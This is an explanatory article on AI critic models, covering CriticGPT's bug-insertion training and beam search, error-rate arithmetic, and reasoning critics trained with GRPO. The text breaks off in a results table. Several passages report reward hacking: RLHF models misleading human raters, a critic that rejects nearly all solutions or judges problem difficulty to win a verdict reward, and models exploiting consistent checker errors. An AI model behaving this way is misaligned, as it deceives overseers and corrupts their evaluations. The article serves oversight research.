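# Critic models that use reinforcement-learned reasoning and extra inference compute

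## What a critic model is and how its mistakes are counted

A critic model is a language model that reads a task and an answer to it, then writes a critique that names specific problems in the answer. The answer may be a computer program, a mathematical proof or a summary, written by a person or another model. Many critics also give an overall verdict on whether the answer is acceptable or flawed. The two main ways to make critics stronger are to train them with reinforcement learning to reason before they judge, and to use more computation on each answer when they run. A critic that finds more real flaws may also report more that do not exist, so a fair measure must include both.

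### What a critic reads and writes

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. ChatGPT was asked to write a Python function that opens the file at a given path but refuses any file outside the directory "/safedir". Its answer converted the path to its full form and then used startswith() to test whether it began with "/safedir". The function would therefore open "/safedir_private/keys.txt", which begins with the same characters but is in a different directory. CriticGPT, a critic model from OpenAI, commented that users could get past the check with a similarly named directory or with a symbolic link, a file that points to another location. It recommended a function that compares whole directory names.

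Researchers often call a critic a "verifier" when they care more about its verdict than its explanation, but in practice the two terms overlap. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of competition mathematics, uses "verifier" and "generative critic" for the same models.

### Why people want critics

Developers train most chatbots partly on human feedback. People rate or compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they prefer. This method assumes that raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) called this assumption a fundamental limitation and warned that models might learn to tell raters what they want to hear.

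*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found that effect in an ordinary training set-up. People typically had three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answer was right. After training on human feedback, the model was no better at the tasks, but the rate at which people approved its wrong answers rose by 24.1% on a set of reading questions and by 18.3% on a set of programming problems.

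Reviewers do better with more time, but careful checking is slow. For their benchmark, Pandit and colleagues had experts, most of them with graduate training in mathematics, check 200 model-written solutions step by step. The work took over 500 hours, or more than two and a half hours per solution. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) write in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that coding systems soon produce more code than people can review thoroughly. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that the remaining errors are likely to be hard to find, because training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and the surviving ones are concentrated where reviewers are least likely to look.

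A critic can help here if checking a reported flaw is easier than finding one. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) built early critics on that idea in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They trained language models to imitate human-written critiques of short summaries, then asked people to list the flaws in other summaries, either alone or with eight model-written critiques. People with the critiques found about 50% more flaws, though most of the extra ones were minor.

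That result alone could mean that people had accepted whatever the model suggested. Saunders and colleagues therefore had some writers plant a subtle flaw in a summary and record what it was. Unaided readers found the planted flaw 27% of the time, compared with 45% for readers who saw the model's critiques. The writers judged 71% of the assisted readers' critiques valid and 73% of the unaided readers', so the extra critiques were about as sound as the rest.

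The experiment used summaries that were easy to evaluate. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), which summarizes the same work, reports that a person needs about ten minutes to evaluate one. It also reports that the critics were better at telling that an answer was flawed than at saying what the flaw was. This is a weakness because a reader who is told only that an answer is flawed has nothing specific to check.

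### Reasoning models and extra compute

A critic that is trained by imitation is limited to the kind of critique that people have already written. In reinforcement learning, the model instead produces several outputs, each output receives a score, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The score can come from a fixed rule, such as whether a final answer matches the known one. When no fixed rule works, the score can come from a reward model, which is a second model that has usually learned from human ratings to score outputs numerically. CriticGPT was trained with a reward model of what people thought of its critiques.

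A chain of thought is the text of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. A reasoning model is a language model trained with reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought. A well-known example is DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated) describes its training. An initial version had no human-written reasoning to copy and learned only from rules that rewarded correct answers and the required format. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that this version's reasoning was strong but hard to read, and that it mixed languages. The developers then added examples of readable reasoning and, in a last stage, scores based on human preferences. A critic that is a reasoning model can trace a program line by line or redo a step of a proof before it gives a verdict.

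All this writing takes computation each time the model is used, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains. This is usually called test-time compute, to distinguish it from the computation used for training. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) distinguishes two forms. In the sequential form, the model writes one longer chain of thought, so a critic reasons about the answer for longer before giving a single critique. In the parallel form, the model produces many separate outputs and some procedure combines them, so a critic writes many independent critiques of the same answer, which must then be filtered, ranked or put to a vote. A developer can also use both forms at once, as *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) points out. Neither form guarantees a better result, and on some tasks longer reasoning lowers accuracy.

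### Four rates

A critic's verdict can be wrong in two ways. The false acceptance rate is the share of flawed answers the critic passes, and the false rejection rate is the share of sound answers it rejects. Recall is the share of flawed answers it catches, so recall and the false acceptance rate add up to 100%. Precision is the share of the critic's complaints that identify real problems worth raising.

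Many critics produce a score instead of a yes or no, and their users set the threshold at which an answer fails. A stricter threshold catches more flawed answers but also rejects more sound ones. This balance is the critic's operating point, and two critics are hard to compare unless their operating points are similar.

Researchers can apply recall and precision to whole answers or to single complaints, and the results may differ widely. A critic can reject a flawed program for a false reason, which counts as a success if only verdicts are scored. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) checked for this in models that review hardware designs. Llama 3.3 70B labelled 74% of the buggy designs as buggy but correctly explained the bug in only 41% of them, which is the useful figure for someone who has to repair the design.

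Papers often express these rates as true and false positives and negatives, and they disagree about which case is the "positive" one. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) treats an incorrect reasoning step as positive, so its false positive rate is the share of sound steps that the verifier flags. Wen and colleagues use the same phrase for the share of wrong answers that people approve, which is the opposite mistake. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, take a valid solution as positive, and so do Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the positive case is the critic's agreement with the answer. Terms that mention acceptance, rejection or flaws do not have this problem, and most of the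 published figures translate directly:

| Source | "Positive" means | Term in the source | Plain equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandit and colleagues | sound | true negative rate | recall |
| Huang and colleagues | sound | true negative rate | recall |
| Nie and colleagues | sound | false negative rate | false rejection rate |
| Wen and colleagues | approved as correct | false positive rate | false acceptance rate |
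| *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* | critic agrees with the answer | false negative | false rejection |
| *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* | flawed | true positive rate | recall |
| *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* | flawed | false positive rate | false rejection rate |

### Real flaws, nitpicks and hallucinated issues

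A complaint may identify a substantial flaw, which is real and makes the answer unacceptable for its purpose, or a nitpick, which is true but too minor to matter for the task. It may also be a hallucinated issue, meaning that the defect does not exist. The startswith() comment describes a substantial flaw because the bug defeats the function's purpose. In the same critique, CriticGPT also objected that the function opened files only for reading and that its error messages might expose internal details. McAleese and colleagues concede that the critique overstates how serious these issues are. If CriticGPT had complained that the function never checked the path, that issue would have been hallucinated.

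McAleese and colleagues asked their raters about nitpicks and "fake problems" (hallucinated issues) in separate questions, because the two do different harm. A hallucinated issue can lead a person to try to fix something that worked. A nitpick mostly wastes attention, though Trębacz and colleagues argue that even a correct remark can be worse than no remark, such as a note about a typing error in someone's private research notebook.

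Whether a flaw is substantial or a nitpick depends on the task. Nie and colleagues have a model sort each complaint as not real, minor or substantial. They observe that an error nobody minds in a proof sketch could cause a severe accident in a production system. Both the critic and anyone who grades it therefore need information about how the answer will be used.

Human graders make mistakes too. Huang and colleagues examined proofs that human experts had marked as correct but a verifier had rejected. Of 20 such rejections by GPT-5, nine pointed to critical errors that the experts had missed, nine concerned minor points and two were nonsense. Of 20 by Qwen3-30B-A3B, a much smaller model, 18 were nonsense. A published false rejection rate can therefore make a strong critic look worse than it is, but may be fairly accurate for a weak one.

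### How the share of flawed answers changes the result

Precision depends on the critic and also on the answers it receives. Suppose that a critic has a recall of 80% and a false rejection rate of 10%, and that it reads 1,000 answers of which 100 are flawed. It catches 80 of the flawed answers and wrongly rejects 90 of the 900 sound ones. Of its 170 rejections, 80 are right, so its precision is 47%. The same critic does much better when half of the answers are flawed:

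| | 100 of 1,000 flawed | 500 of 1,000 flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed answers caught | 80 | 400 |
| Flawed answers passed | 20 | 100 |
| Sound answers rejected | 90 | 50 |
| Sound answers passed | 810 | 450 |
| Precision | 47% | 89% |

The critic is the same in both columns, but the base rate, the share of answers that are flawed, is different. If *b* is the base rate, *R* is recall and *F* is the false rejection rate, the precision of the verdicts is *bR* / (*bR* + (1 − *b*)*F*). When flaws are rare, the second term in the denominator dominates, and even a low false rejection rate produces more false alarms than real catches.

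Mahmud's test pairs every buggy design with a correct one, so exactly half of its items are flawed. This works well for measuring recall and false rejection, but a precision figure from such a test would be too optimistic for a team whose code is mostly right. A clean verdict would be more reliable for that team than it is on the test. In the first column, 2% of the answers that the critic passes are flawed, compared with 18% in the second.

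Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is a poor guide when either sound or flawed answers are rare. In the first column the critic's accuracy is 89%, but a critic that passed every answer would score 90%. Pandit and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating the share of correct verdicts separately for sound and flawed answers. Their measures include the ordinary average of the two shares and the harmonic mean, which drops sharply if either share is low. On whole solutions, GPT-4.1 had an average of 59% but a harmonic mean of 34%. Those two figures imply that it passed about 98% of the sound solutions and caught about 20% of the flawed ones.

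In research mathematics, valid answers are often rare, and a critic's mistakes make extra work for the experts who read whatever it passes. Nie and colleagues derive how many candidates an expert must read for each valid one that survives. If *p* is the share of candidates that are valid, *A* is the false acceptance rate and *F* is the false rejection rate, the number is 1 + (1 − *p*)*A* / (*p*(1 − *F*)). If one candidate in 100 is valid, an expert without a critic reads 100 candidates for each valid one. With the critic from the table, the number falls to 23, and if recall rises from 80% to 90% with no change in false rejections, it falls to 12. In both cases, the critic discards one in ten valid solutions before the expert sees them.

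## How CriticGPT samples many critiques and keeps the best

OpenAI announced CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4, in June 2024, a few months before the first reasoning models appeared. Current critics are much stronger, but CriticGPT's design is still a useful starting point because it combined reinforcement learning with a search over many critiques of the same answer. The search also let users directly control the balance between missed bugs and false complaints.

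### Bugs inserted on purpose

McAleese and colleagues took questions and answers from ChatGPT's training pipeline and kept the answers in which at least half the lines were Python. They then paid contractors from the same pool that rated ChatGPT's answers to add subtle bugs to the code, a step they call tampering. After adding a bug, the contractor wrote a description of it as if they had just caught it while reviewing someone else's code.

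The contractors also had to make the bugs hard to find. They could run an existing critic on the altered program, and were told to confirm that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. McAleese and colleagues did not enforce this rule strictly, but found that it made the bugs noticeably subtler for both critics and the research team. They updated the critic twice during the project, so contractors tested some bugs against ChatGPT and others against an early version of CriticGPT.

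Judging by the token counts that McAleese and colleagues published, there were about 7,300 tampered answers and 5,700 unmodified ones. The tampered answers averaged about 400 tokens (words or parts of words), so most of these programs were short.

Contractors inserted bugs into ChatGPT's answers, though collecting critiques of the unchanged answers would have been simpler. Many of the original answers had no serious flaw, and a critic learns little from them. Raters also had trouble judging critiques of these answers. They might be unable to check an obscure claim about a software library, and if a critique missed a serious bug, they might miss it too. Their ratings would then depend heavily on style. A contractor who has just inserted a bug knows of at least one serious flaw and can easily see whether a critique mentions it.

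Agreement between raters supports this reasoning. When two contractors compared the same pair of critiques of an ordinary low-rated answer, they often disagreed about which was better. They agreed significantly more often when the code contained an inserted bug and they could read its description. They also agreed more often on whether a critique included the known bug than on whether it contained nitpicks or missed anything important.

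McAleese and colleagues also trained critics without tampered code. In an automated evaluation that used GPT-4 instead of human raters, these critics did far worse on both inserted and natural bugs. The researchers suspect that inconsistent ratings produced a worse reward model.

### From ratings to a trained critic

After tampering with a program, the contractor compared four critiques of it, three from models and one "gold critique" made from the contractor's own bug descriptions. The contractor scored each critique from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it mentioned the inserted bug, whether it missed any clear and severe problem, and how good it was overall. The instructions told contractors to favour accurate, comprehensive and concise critiques. Contractors tended to overrate their own critiques, though they occasionally judged a model's critique more helpful.

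McAleese and colleagues then trained a reward model to predict the overall rankings. Its training data also included ratings of ordinary ChatGPT answers. In the last stage, they used the reward model's scores to train the critic with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that keeps training stable by limiting how much each update can change the model. A false complaint could still score well if it was convincing enough.

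Reinforcement learning made the critic more cautious. On natural bugs, its complaints were much more precise than those of ChatGPT prompted for a critique, but it sometimes missed more bugs, partly because ChatGPT had received much more training overall. McAleese and colleagues therefore trained another version of ChatGPT with a budget closer to CriticGPT's, and CriticGPT had higher precision and recall than that version. They also noticed that CriticGPT had learned not to report kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs.

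### Force Sampling Beam Search

McAleese and colleagues used a procedure called Force Sampling Beam Search to get longer critiques from this cautious critic. A beam search builds a text in stages and keeps only the few best versions at each stage. This method suits CriticGPT's critiques because they consist of separate comments, each attached to a "highlight", a passage quoted from the answer.

The search has five steps:

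1. It starts the critique with three backticks, the characters that open a highlight. The critic must now quote part of the answer and comment on it. It writes four alternative critiques from this starting point.
2. The reward model scores the four critiques, and the search keeps the best two.
3. The search removes the marker that ends each of these two critiques. It also deletes the last paragraph if that paragraph has no highlight, as with a closing remark that the issues need fixing. It then adds another three backticks, and the critic continues each critique in four ways.
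4. Scoring and continuation repeat until the critic has completed four rounds of writing.
5. The search compares all the critiques from all the rounds and selects one.

The first round produces four critiques. Each of the other three rounds produces eight, because the critic continues each of two critiques in four ways. The total is 4 × (2 × 3 + 1) = 28 critiques. Short critiques from the first round remain candidates, so the search can still select one of them if the later comments add little.

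The final choice is the critique with the highest value of

reward score + length modifier × number of highlights.

The length modifier is a number that the user sets. An invented example shows how it works. Suppose that a program calculates average monthly sales from a file, and that the search has produced three leading critiques:

- Critique A has two highlights. It correctly reports that the program skips the last row and that it crashes on an empty file.
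- Critique B has four highlights. It adds a third real bug, a confusion of days and months in the dates, and a nitpick about a variable name.
- Critique C has six highlights. It contains everything in B and two hallucinated issues.

The reward model gives them scores of 2.0, 1.6 and 0.6. The table shows their totals for three values of the modifier, with the winner in bold:

| Critique | Highlights | Reward score | Total at modifier 0 | Total at modifier 0.3 | Total at modifier 0.6 |
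|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2.0 | **2.0** | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| B | 4 | 1.6 | 1.6 | **2.8** | 4.0 |
| C | 6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.4 | **4.2** |

The modifier is the drop in reward score that the search will accept for one more highlight. B has two more highlights than A and scores 0.4 lower, a drop of 0.2 per highlight, so the search prefers B to A once the modifier is above 0.2. From B to C, the score drops by 0.5 per highlight, so the search chooses C once the modifier is above 0.5. In this example, raising the modifier from 0 to 0.3 gives a critique with one more bug and one more nitpick, while raising it to 0.6 adds two false complaints and no further bug.

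McAleese and colleagues tried four settings, at which the chosen critiques averaged two, three, four and five highlights. Most of their CriticGPT results use the four-highlight setting. Changing the setting moves the critic to another operating point without retraining.

In the CriticGPT experiments, longer critiques were more likely to include a given bug, but also more likely to include nitpicks and hallucinated issues. On natural bugs, search settings that made critiques more comprehensive also produced more spurious claims. The same search and reward model made ChatGPT's critiques more comprehensive too, but ChatGPT did not reach high precision at any setting. The search can only choose among critiques that the model writes, so it could not replace the critic's training.

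### Results on inserted and natural bugs

McAleese and colleagues used two main test sets. One contained tampered programs that they had kept out of training. The other contained ChatGPT's own mistakes, which a contractor had noticed and described during ordinary rating work. These natural bugs were less severe on average and easier for people to find, as expected, since a person had already found them.

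For comparison, contractors also wrote critiques by hand. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took a median of about 50 minutes per critique. They could run the code and consult reference manuals. Other contractors then rated the human and model critiques without knowing which was which.

Raters preferred model critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs, and they preferred CriticGPT's critiques 63% of the time on natural bugs. The published range for the 63% figure, 60.5% to 65.1%, is a 69% confidence interval. The more usual 95% interval would run from roughly 58% to 67%. The lead over human reviewers is therefore clear on both kinds of bugs, but much smaller on natural ones.

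Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's in 63% of cases with naturally occurring bugs. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) attributes this partly to CriticGPT producing fewer nitpicks and hallucinated issues.

Typical contractors wrote the human critiques, and McAleese and colleagues accept that some people could surely do better. They think the contractors fell behind mainly because they made fewer comments. Some contractors also lacked knowledge of the particular libraries in the code, and some of the inserted bugs were very hard to find.

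McAleese and colleagues also compared the benefit of critic training with that of a larger model. They trained critics of several sizes and measured how often each missed an inserted bug. By extending the trend for ordinary ChatGPT models, they estimated that such a model would need about 30 times more pre-training compute to match CriticGPT without the search. Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They describe this extrapolation as naive, and it also favours CriticGPT because the test used the kind of bug on which CriticGPT had trained.

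OpenAI also trained simple classifiers to predict whether someone had tampered with a program. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still found the inserted bug about 54% of the time. OpenAI's 2022 critics were better at recognizing a flawed answer than at explaining the flaw, but these critics could often name a flaw that a classifier had missed.

### Errors in "flawless" answers

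Most of ChatGPT's training data is not code. To test whether the critic was useful on this data, McAleese and colleagues selected many answers that a first contractor had rated "flawless" and had CriticGPT, without the search, write one critique of each. If the critique reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these reviews, the contractor agreed that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the answer's rating substantially. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor rated only 6% of "flawless" answers that low.

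The critic had not trained on critiques of such tasks, so the result suggests that its skill extends beyond code. However, the two percentages describe different groups of answers. The critic had selected the first group by finding fault with the answers, so they may have been worse to begin with. The contractors who reviewed them had also read an argument against each answer, which may have helped them notice a flaw or persuaded them that a sound answer was bad. Saunders and colleagues had used planted flaws to separate these effects, but this check had no such control.

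The 24% also means that reviewers did not confirm a serious problem after about three in four of the critic's alarms. McAleese and colleagues improved on this by ranking the critiques with the reward model. When contractors reviewed the answers with the highest-scoring critiques first, they found more problems and saw fewer hallucinated issues.

### People and the critic together

McAleese and colleagues also gave some contractors a critique from CriticGPT to start from. The contractors could keep, edit or delete its comments and add their own. They mostly filtered the comments, often keeping them unchanged or deleting them, and less often rewording them or adding new ones.

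On natural bugs, contractors with CriticGPT wrote substantially more comprehensive critiques than contractors alone. Their critiques were no more comprehensive than those from CriticGPT alone, but they included fewer nitpicks and hallucinated issues. McAleese and colleagues found that no search setting let CriticGPT alone do as well as the teams, which made fewer spurious claims for the same level of comprehensiveness.

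People working alone still made the fewest spurious claims, so some of the critic's false complaints must have survived the contractors' review. OpenAI acknowledges that trainers sometimes make labelling mistakes after seeing a hallucinated issue. Raters preferred the teams' critiques to those of unassisted people in 60% of cases. That is close to the 63% for CriticGPT alone, so these preferences do not show that adding a person made the critiques better overall. The teams' advantage was in precision, and it required a contractor's time for every answer.

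In another experiment, critiques did not significantly improve people's ability to identify correct solutions. McAleese and colleagues collected correct and incorrect solutions to difficult programming-contest problems, using the problems' tests to tell them apart. They showed contractors one of each, along with critiques of both, and asked which was correct. The contractors had 20 minutes and could not run the code.

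This was an early critic without Force Sampling Beam Search. ChatGPT needed many attempts to produce solutions to such hard problems, while the critic wrote only one critique of each. McAleese and colleagues suspect that this difference in compute caused the failure, but they did not test whether giving the critic more compute would have helped.

### Short programs and unnatural bugs

CriticGPT read a single block of code, with no access to other files. McAleese and colleagues did not study bugs spread over many lines, which are harder to point to and explain. Trębacz and colleagues later built a code reviewer for OpenAI that can search a whole codebase and run programs. They write that CriticGPT "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice".

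The inserted bugs were also quite different from the mistakes models make on their own. Evidence from hardware design suggests this can affect test results. Mahmud compared bugs that language models wrote by accident with artificial bugs made by changing one operator in a correct design. Across 12 models and the same designs, the reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 artificial ones. Mahmud suggests that a changed operator is easy to see, while a model's own bug sits in code generated to look right.

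In the CriticGPT tests, by contrast, the inserted bugs were harder for people to find than the natural ones. Contractors had designed the inserted bugs to escape a critic, while the natural ones were limited to bugs someone had already caught. Artificial bugs can therefore make a test too easy or too hard. They can also leave gaps in what a critic learns, as when CriticGPT overlooked rarer kinds of error.

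Later researchers have tried to produce more realistic errors. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) asked coding agents to add features to existing software and collected the cases where the agents accidentally broke its tests. Models trained on 1,200 of these bugs did 2% better than models trained on 3,000 bugs from other collections. But these models learned to repair software, and the experiment did not test whether such bugs also make better critics.

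McAleese and colleagues had suggested training a model to insert the errors. *SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this for mathematical reasoning. One model rewrote a correct step of a solution to make it wrong, and a critic tried to detect the error. To check that the change was harmful, another model tried several times to complete the solution from each version of the step. An altered step counted only if this model succeeded at least 75% of the time from the original step and never from the altered one. The critic gained a point for catching the error and lost one for missing it, and the model that inserted the error received the opposite score.

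Both models then trained on the results. The critic's accuracy on ProcessBench, a human-annotated benchmark of mathematical reasoning, rose from 70.8% to 77.7%. At least in mathematics, then, a critic can improve by competing with a model that invents errors, without people labeling each new error.

### The unknown best balance for training

McAleese and colleagues say that CriticGPT's absolute rate of nitpicks and hallucinated issues was still quite high. In one published example, at least one of CriticGPT's comments on a short encryption program describes a bug that does not exist. More recent models still face the same trade-off between finding more bugs and raising more false alarms. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, had a model review short Python functions, some correct and some with bugs that the visible tests had missed. Going from one reading to eight raised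 recall from 10.7% to 30.0%, but 16.0% of the correct functions were rejected in at least one of the eight readings.

The length modifier lets a developer choose a point on this trade-off, but McAleese and colleagues did not know which point was best for training ChatGPT. To find out, they would have had to collect a separate set of human ratings at each setting and train a model on each set. This was too expensive, so they assumed that catching more bugs leads to better ratings and a better model. But they cautioned that a critic may remove some human biases while introducing consistent new ones, which could make training worse.

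*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of reinforcement learning with imperfect checkers, suggests that this concern is justified. It concludes that the kind of error matters more than how often errors occur. Random errors mostly slow learning. But if a checker consistently accepts some kind of wrong answer, the model can learn to produce that kind, and its real performance may stop improving or collapse.

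The better balance also depends on the training method. In *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on its own programs after filtering them with tests, keeping the number of training programs fixed. Discarding three quarters of the correct programs barely changed later performance, but performance fell by 1.58 percentage points when a quarter of the programs that passed the filter were wrong.

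The pattern changed when they used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that scores each output against others for the same input. False rejections then had the stronger effect on the training signal, because they pushed the model away from correct programs. These experiments used automatic tests instead of human ratings, so they do not establish the best setting for CriticGPT, but they show that a developer who changes the training method may also need to change the critic's operating point.

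## Training a reasoning critic with reinforcement learning

CriticGPT learned from human ratings of its critiques. Many mathematics problems, however, have a known final answer, and programming problems often come with tests, so a program can check whether an answer is right, and therefore whether a critic judged it correctly or helped another model fix it. Since early 2025, researchers have used such checks to train critics that reason before giving a verdict.

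### How GRPO compares critiques

Most of these projects use GRPO, which compares several critiques of the same answer. One round of training has five steps:

1. The training program picks a task and one answer to it.
2. The critic writes a group of critiques of that answer.
3. The program gives each critique a reward according to a fixed rule.
4. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives the critique's advantage.
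5. It adjusts the critic so that critiques with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage become less likely.

If *r* is the reward of one critique, *μ* is the mean of the group and *σ* is its standard deviation, the advantage is

*A* = (*r* − *μ*) / *σ*.

Suppose the critic writes four critiques that earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5. Every reward is 0.5 away from the mean, so the standard deviation is 0.5 and the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. If only the first critique had succeeded, its advantage would be about +1.73 and the others' about −0.58 each, so a rare success has a stronger effect. If all four critiques succeed or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the critic learns nothing from that answer.

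Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, first tried PPO, the algorithm OpenAI had used for CriticGPT. PPO usually relies on a second network that learns to predict rewards. In their experiments, this network's predictions were unstable, which they attribute to the difficulty of identifying which part of a critique earned the reward. GRPO doesn't need this network because it compares each critique's reward with the rewards of the other critiques in its group.

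### Two kinds of reward

The verdict reward pays the critic for judging the answer correctly. If *c* is 1 for a sound answer and 0 for a flawed one, and *v* is the critic's verdict on the same scale, then

verdict reward = 1 if *v* = *c*, and 0 otherwise.

The revision reward pays the critic for a useful critique. Another model reads the critique and revises the answer *m* times, and then

revision reward = (number of correct revisions) / *m*.

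The verdict reward takes little compute because it needs only one comparison, but it depends only on the critique's verdict, so it does not penalize invented reasons. The revision reward depends on the content of the critique, but also on the skill of the model that revises the answer, and it takes far more compute. In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) sampled eight critiques of each answer and eight revisions for each critique, so a single answer could require 64 revisions.

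### Training on verdicts

In *Heimdall*, Shi and Jin (2025) trained a reasoning model using only the verdict reward. They gave the model competition problems with proposed solutions, and a reward of 1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. They used PPO, which worked well with this simpler reward.

Shi and Jin tested the critic on solutions to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition whose answers are whole numbers. Its accuracy on the 2024 problems rose from 62.5% to 94.5% during training, while its responses became longer. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini scored 80.9% on the same test. Accuracy reached about 97.5% when they sampled up to 64 verdicts on each solution and took a majority vote. It reached 96.0% on the 2025 problems, a fairer test because they had used the 2024 problems to choose the best version of the critic. Voting removes the critic's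 occasional mistakes but not those it makes most of the time.

The critic's verdicts also helped select solutions. A majority vote among another model's solutions to the 2025 problems levelled off at 70% accuracy. A selection rule that combined the votes with the verdicts reached 83.3%, using 256 solutions per problem and 64 verdicts per solution.

Shi and Jin trained the critic only on problems with a final answer, so they also tested it on ten model-written proofs of olympiad problems. Human experts judged two of the proofs sound and eight flawed. The critic accepted both sound proofs and rejected seven of the flawed ones. This suggests that its skill extends to proofs, but ten cases are too few to estimate an error rate.

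*DeepCritic* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a critic to read a mathematical solution step by step and name the first wrong step, or report that there is none. The critic earns a reward of 1 only if this judgement is right, so it cannot earn the reward just by guessing that there is an error somewhere.

The researchers first trained the critic on examples of careful critiques. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, critiqued each step of a solution, then examined the step again from another angle or looked for mistakes in its first critique. The researchers merged the two passes into one text and kept only solutions for which every second-pass verdict matched the human label. In the final set, the first pass had misjudged 565 of the 4,100 wrong steps, so the critic also had examples of how to correct itself.

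Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce such examples. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on about 4,500 critiques raised its average F1 score on three error-finding benchmarks from 34.1 to 54.1. F1 here is the harmonic mean of the model's accuracy on sound solutions and its accuracy in locating the first error in flawed ones. GRPO on 40,700 human-labelled solutions then raised the average to 67.1.

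Human labels for individual steps are expensive, so the researchers also generated labels automatically. They cut a flawed solution off after each step and had a model complete it several times from there. They labelled a step as the first error if every completion from that step and from all later steps failed, while more than half of the completions from each earlier step succeeded. Training with GRPO on 14,200 automatically labelled solutions reached 63.5 and recovered most of the gain without new human labelling.

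However, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model of the same size, scored 63.4 without any training as a critic. When each critic voted over eight samples, the best DeepCritic model scored only slightly higher than the DeepSeek model, 70.5 to 69.9. General training in reasoning had therefore given the DeepSeek model much of the same skill.

### How a critic can exploit the verdict reward

How well a verdict reward works depends on the mix of correct and incorrect solutions in the training data. In *Critique to Verify*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained a critic on data in which about 75% of the solutions were wrong, and it soon began to reject almost every solution.

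The reason is that a critic that always answers "wrong" earns an average reward of 0.75 when three quarters of the solutions are wrong. A much more useful critic, with a recall of 70% and a false rejection rate of 10%, also earns 0.75 (0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.9). If half of the solutions are wrong, the useful critic earns 0.80 and the constant answer only 0.50. The problem disappeared when Yang, Guo and colleagues switched to equal numbers of right and wrong solutions.

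Even when right and wrong solutions are balanced across the whole dataset, Shi and Jin point out that a critic can learn to judge the difficulty of a problem instead of the solution. If every sampled solution to a hard problem is wrong and every solution to an easy one is right, the critic can score well by accepting answers to easy problems and rejecting answers to hard ones. Shi and Jin removed both kinds of problem from the training data. Each remaining problem had both right and wrong solutions, so the critic had to look for differences between them. Accuracy was clearly higher than in a run that kept the removed problems.

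Yang, Guo and colleagues used their balanced critic to decide when a system should decline to answer. A solver wrote 16 solutions to each mathematics problem, and the critic wrote 16 critiques of each solution. Each solution's score was the share of its critiques that accepted it. The system chose an answer by a vote weighted by these scores, but declined to answer if the solutions that gave the winning answer had an average score below 0.20.

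The "honesty score" awards 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer, averaged over all problems and multiplied by 100. With a 1.5-billion-parameter solver, an ordinary majority vote scored 11.4. A critic trained only with supervised fine-tuning raised this to 20.5, and adding reinforcement learning raised it to 32.7. With a 7-billion-parameter solver, the three scores were 23.6, 30.2 and 31.3, so reinforcement learning added only 1.1 points, compared with 12.2 for the smaller solver.

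Their fine-tuning data also shows that a critique with the right verdict can still be inaccurate. A small model was given the correct solution and wrote the critiques, and the researchers kept only those with the right verdict. When people checked 30-item samples, they judged the content accurate in only 77% to 80% of cases.

### Training on revisions

Xie and colleagues used the revision reward to train a critic for code, in a method they call CTRL. The critic and the model that wrote and revised the programs both started as Qwen2.5-Coder, a 32-billion-parameter model. Only the critic changed during training. It earned a reward of 1 if the revised program passed all the tests and 0 otherwise.

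The training data came from 18,820 competitive programming problems. First, the researchers ran a solution to each problem and gave the critic a hint based on the result. If a program failed some tests, the hint contained a failing input with the expected and actual outputs. They then fine-tuned the critic on the critiques it had written with these hints, but left the hints out so it would learn to find faults by reading the code. Finally, they trained the critic with GRPO, using four solutions to each problem and groups of eight critiques.

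On CodeContests, a benchmark of difficult programming problems, the model solved 7.88% of the problems without a critic. One round of revision had these results:

| Critic | Solved after revision | Wrong programs repaired | Right programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen2.5-Coder | 8.36% | 2.30% | 1.82% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 8.36% | 3.52% | 3.03% |
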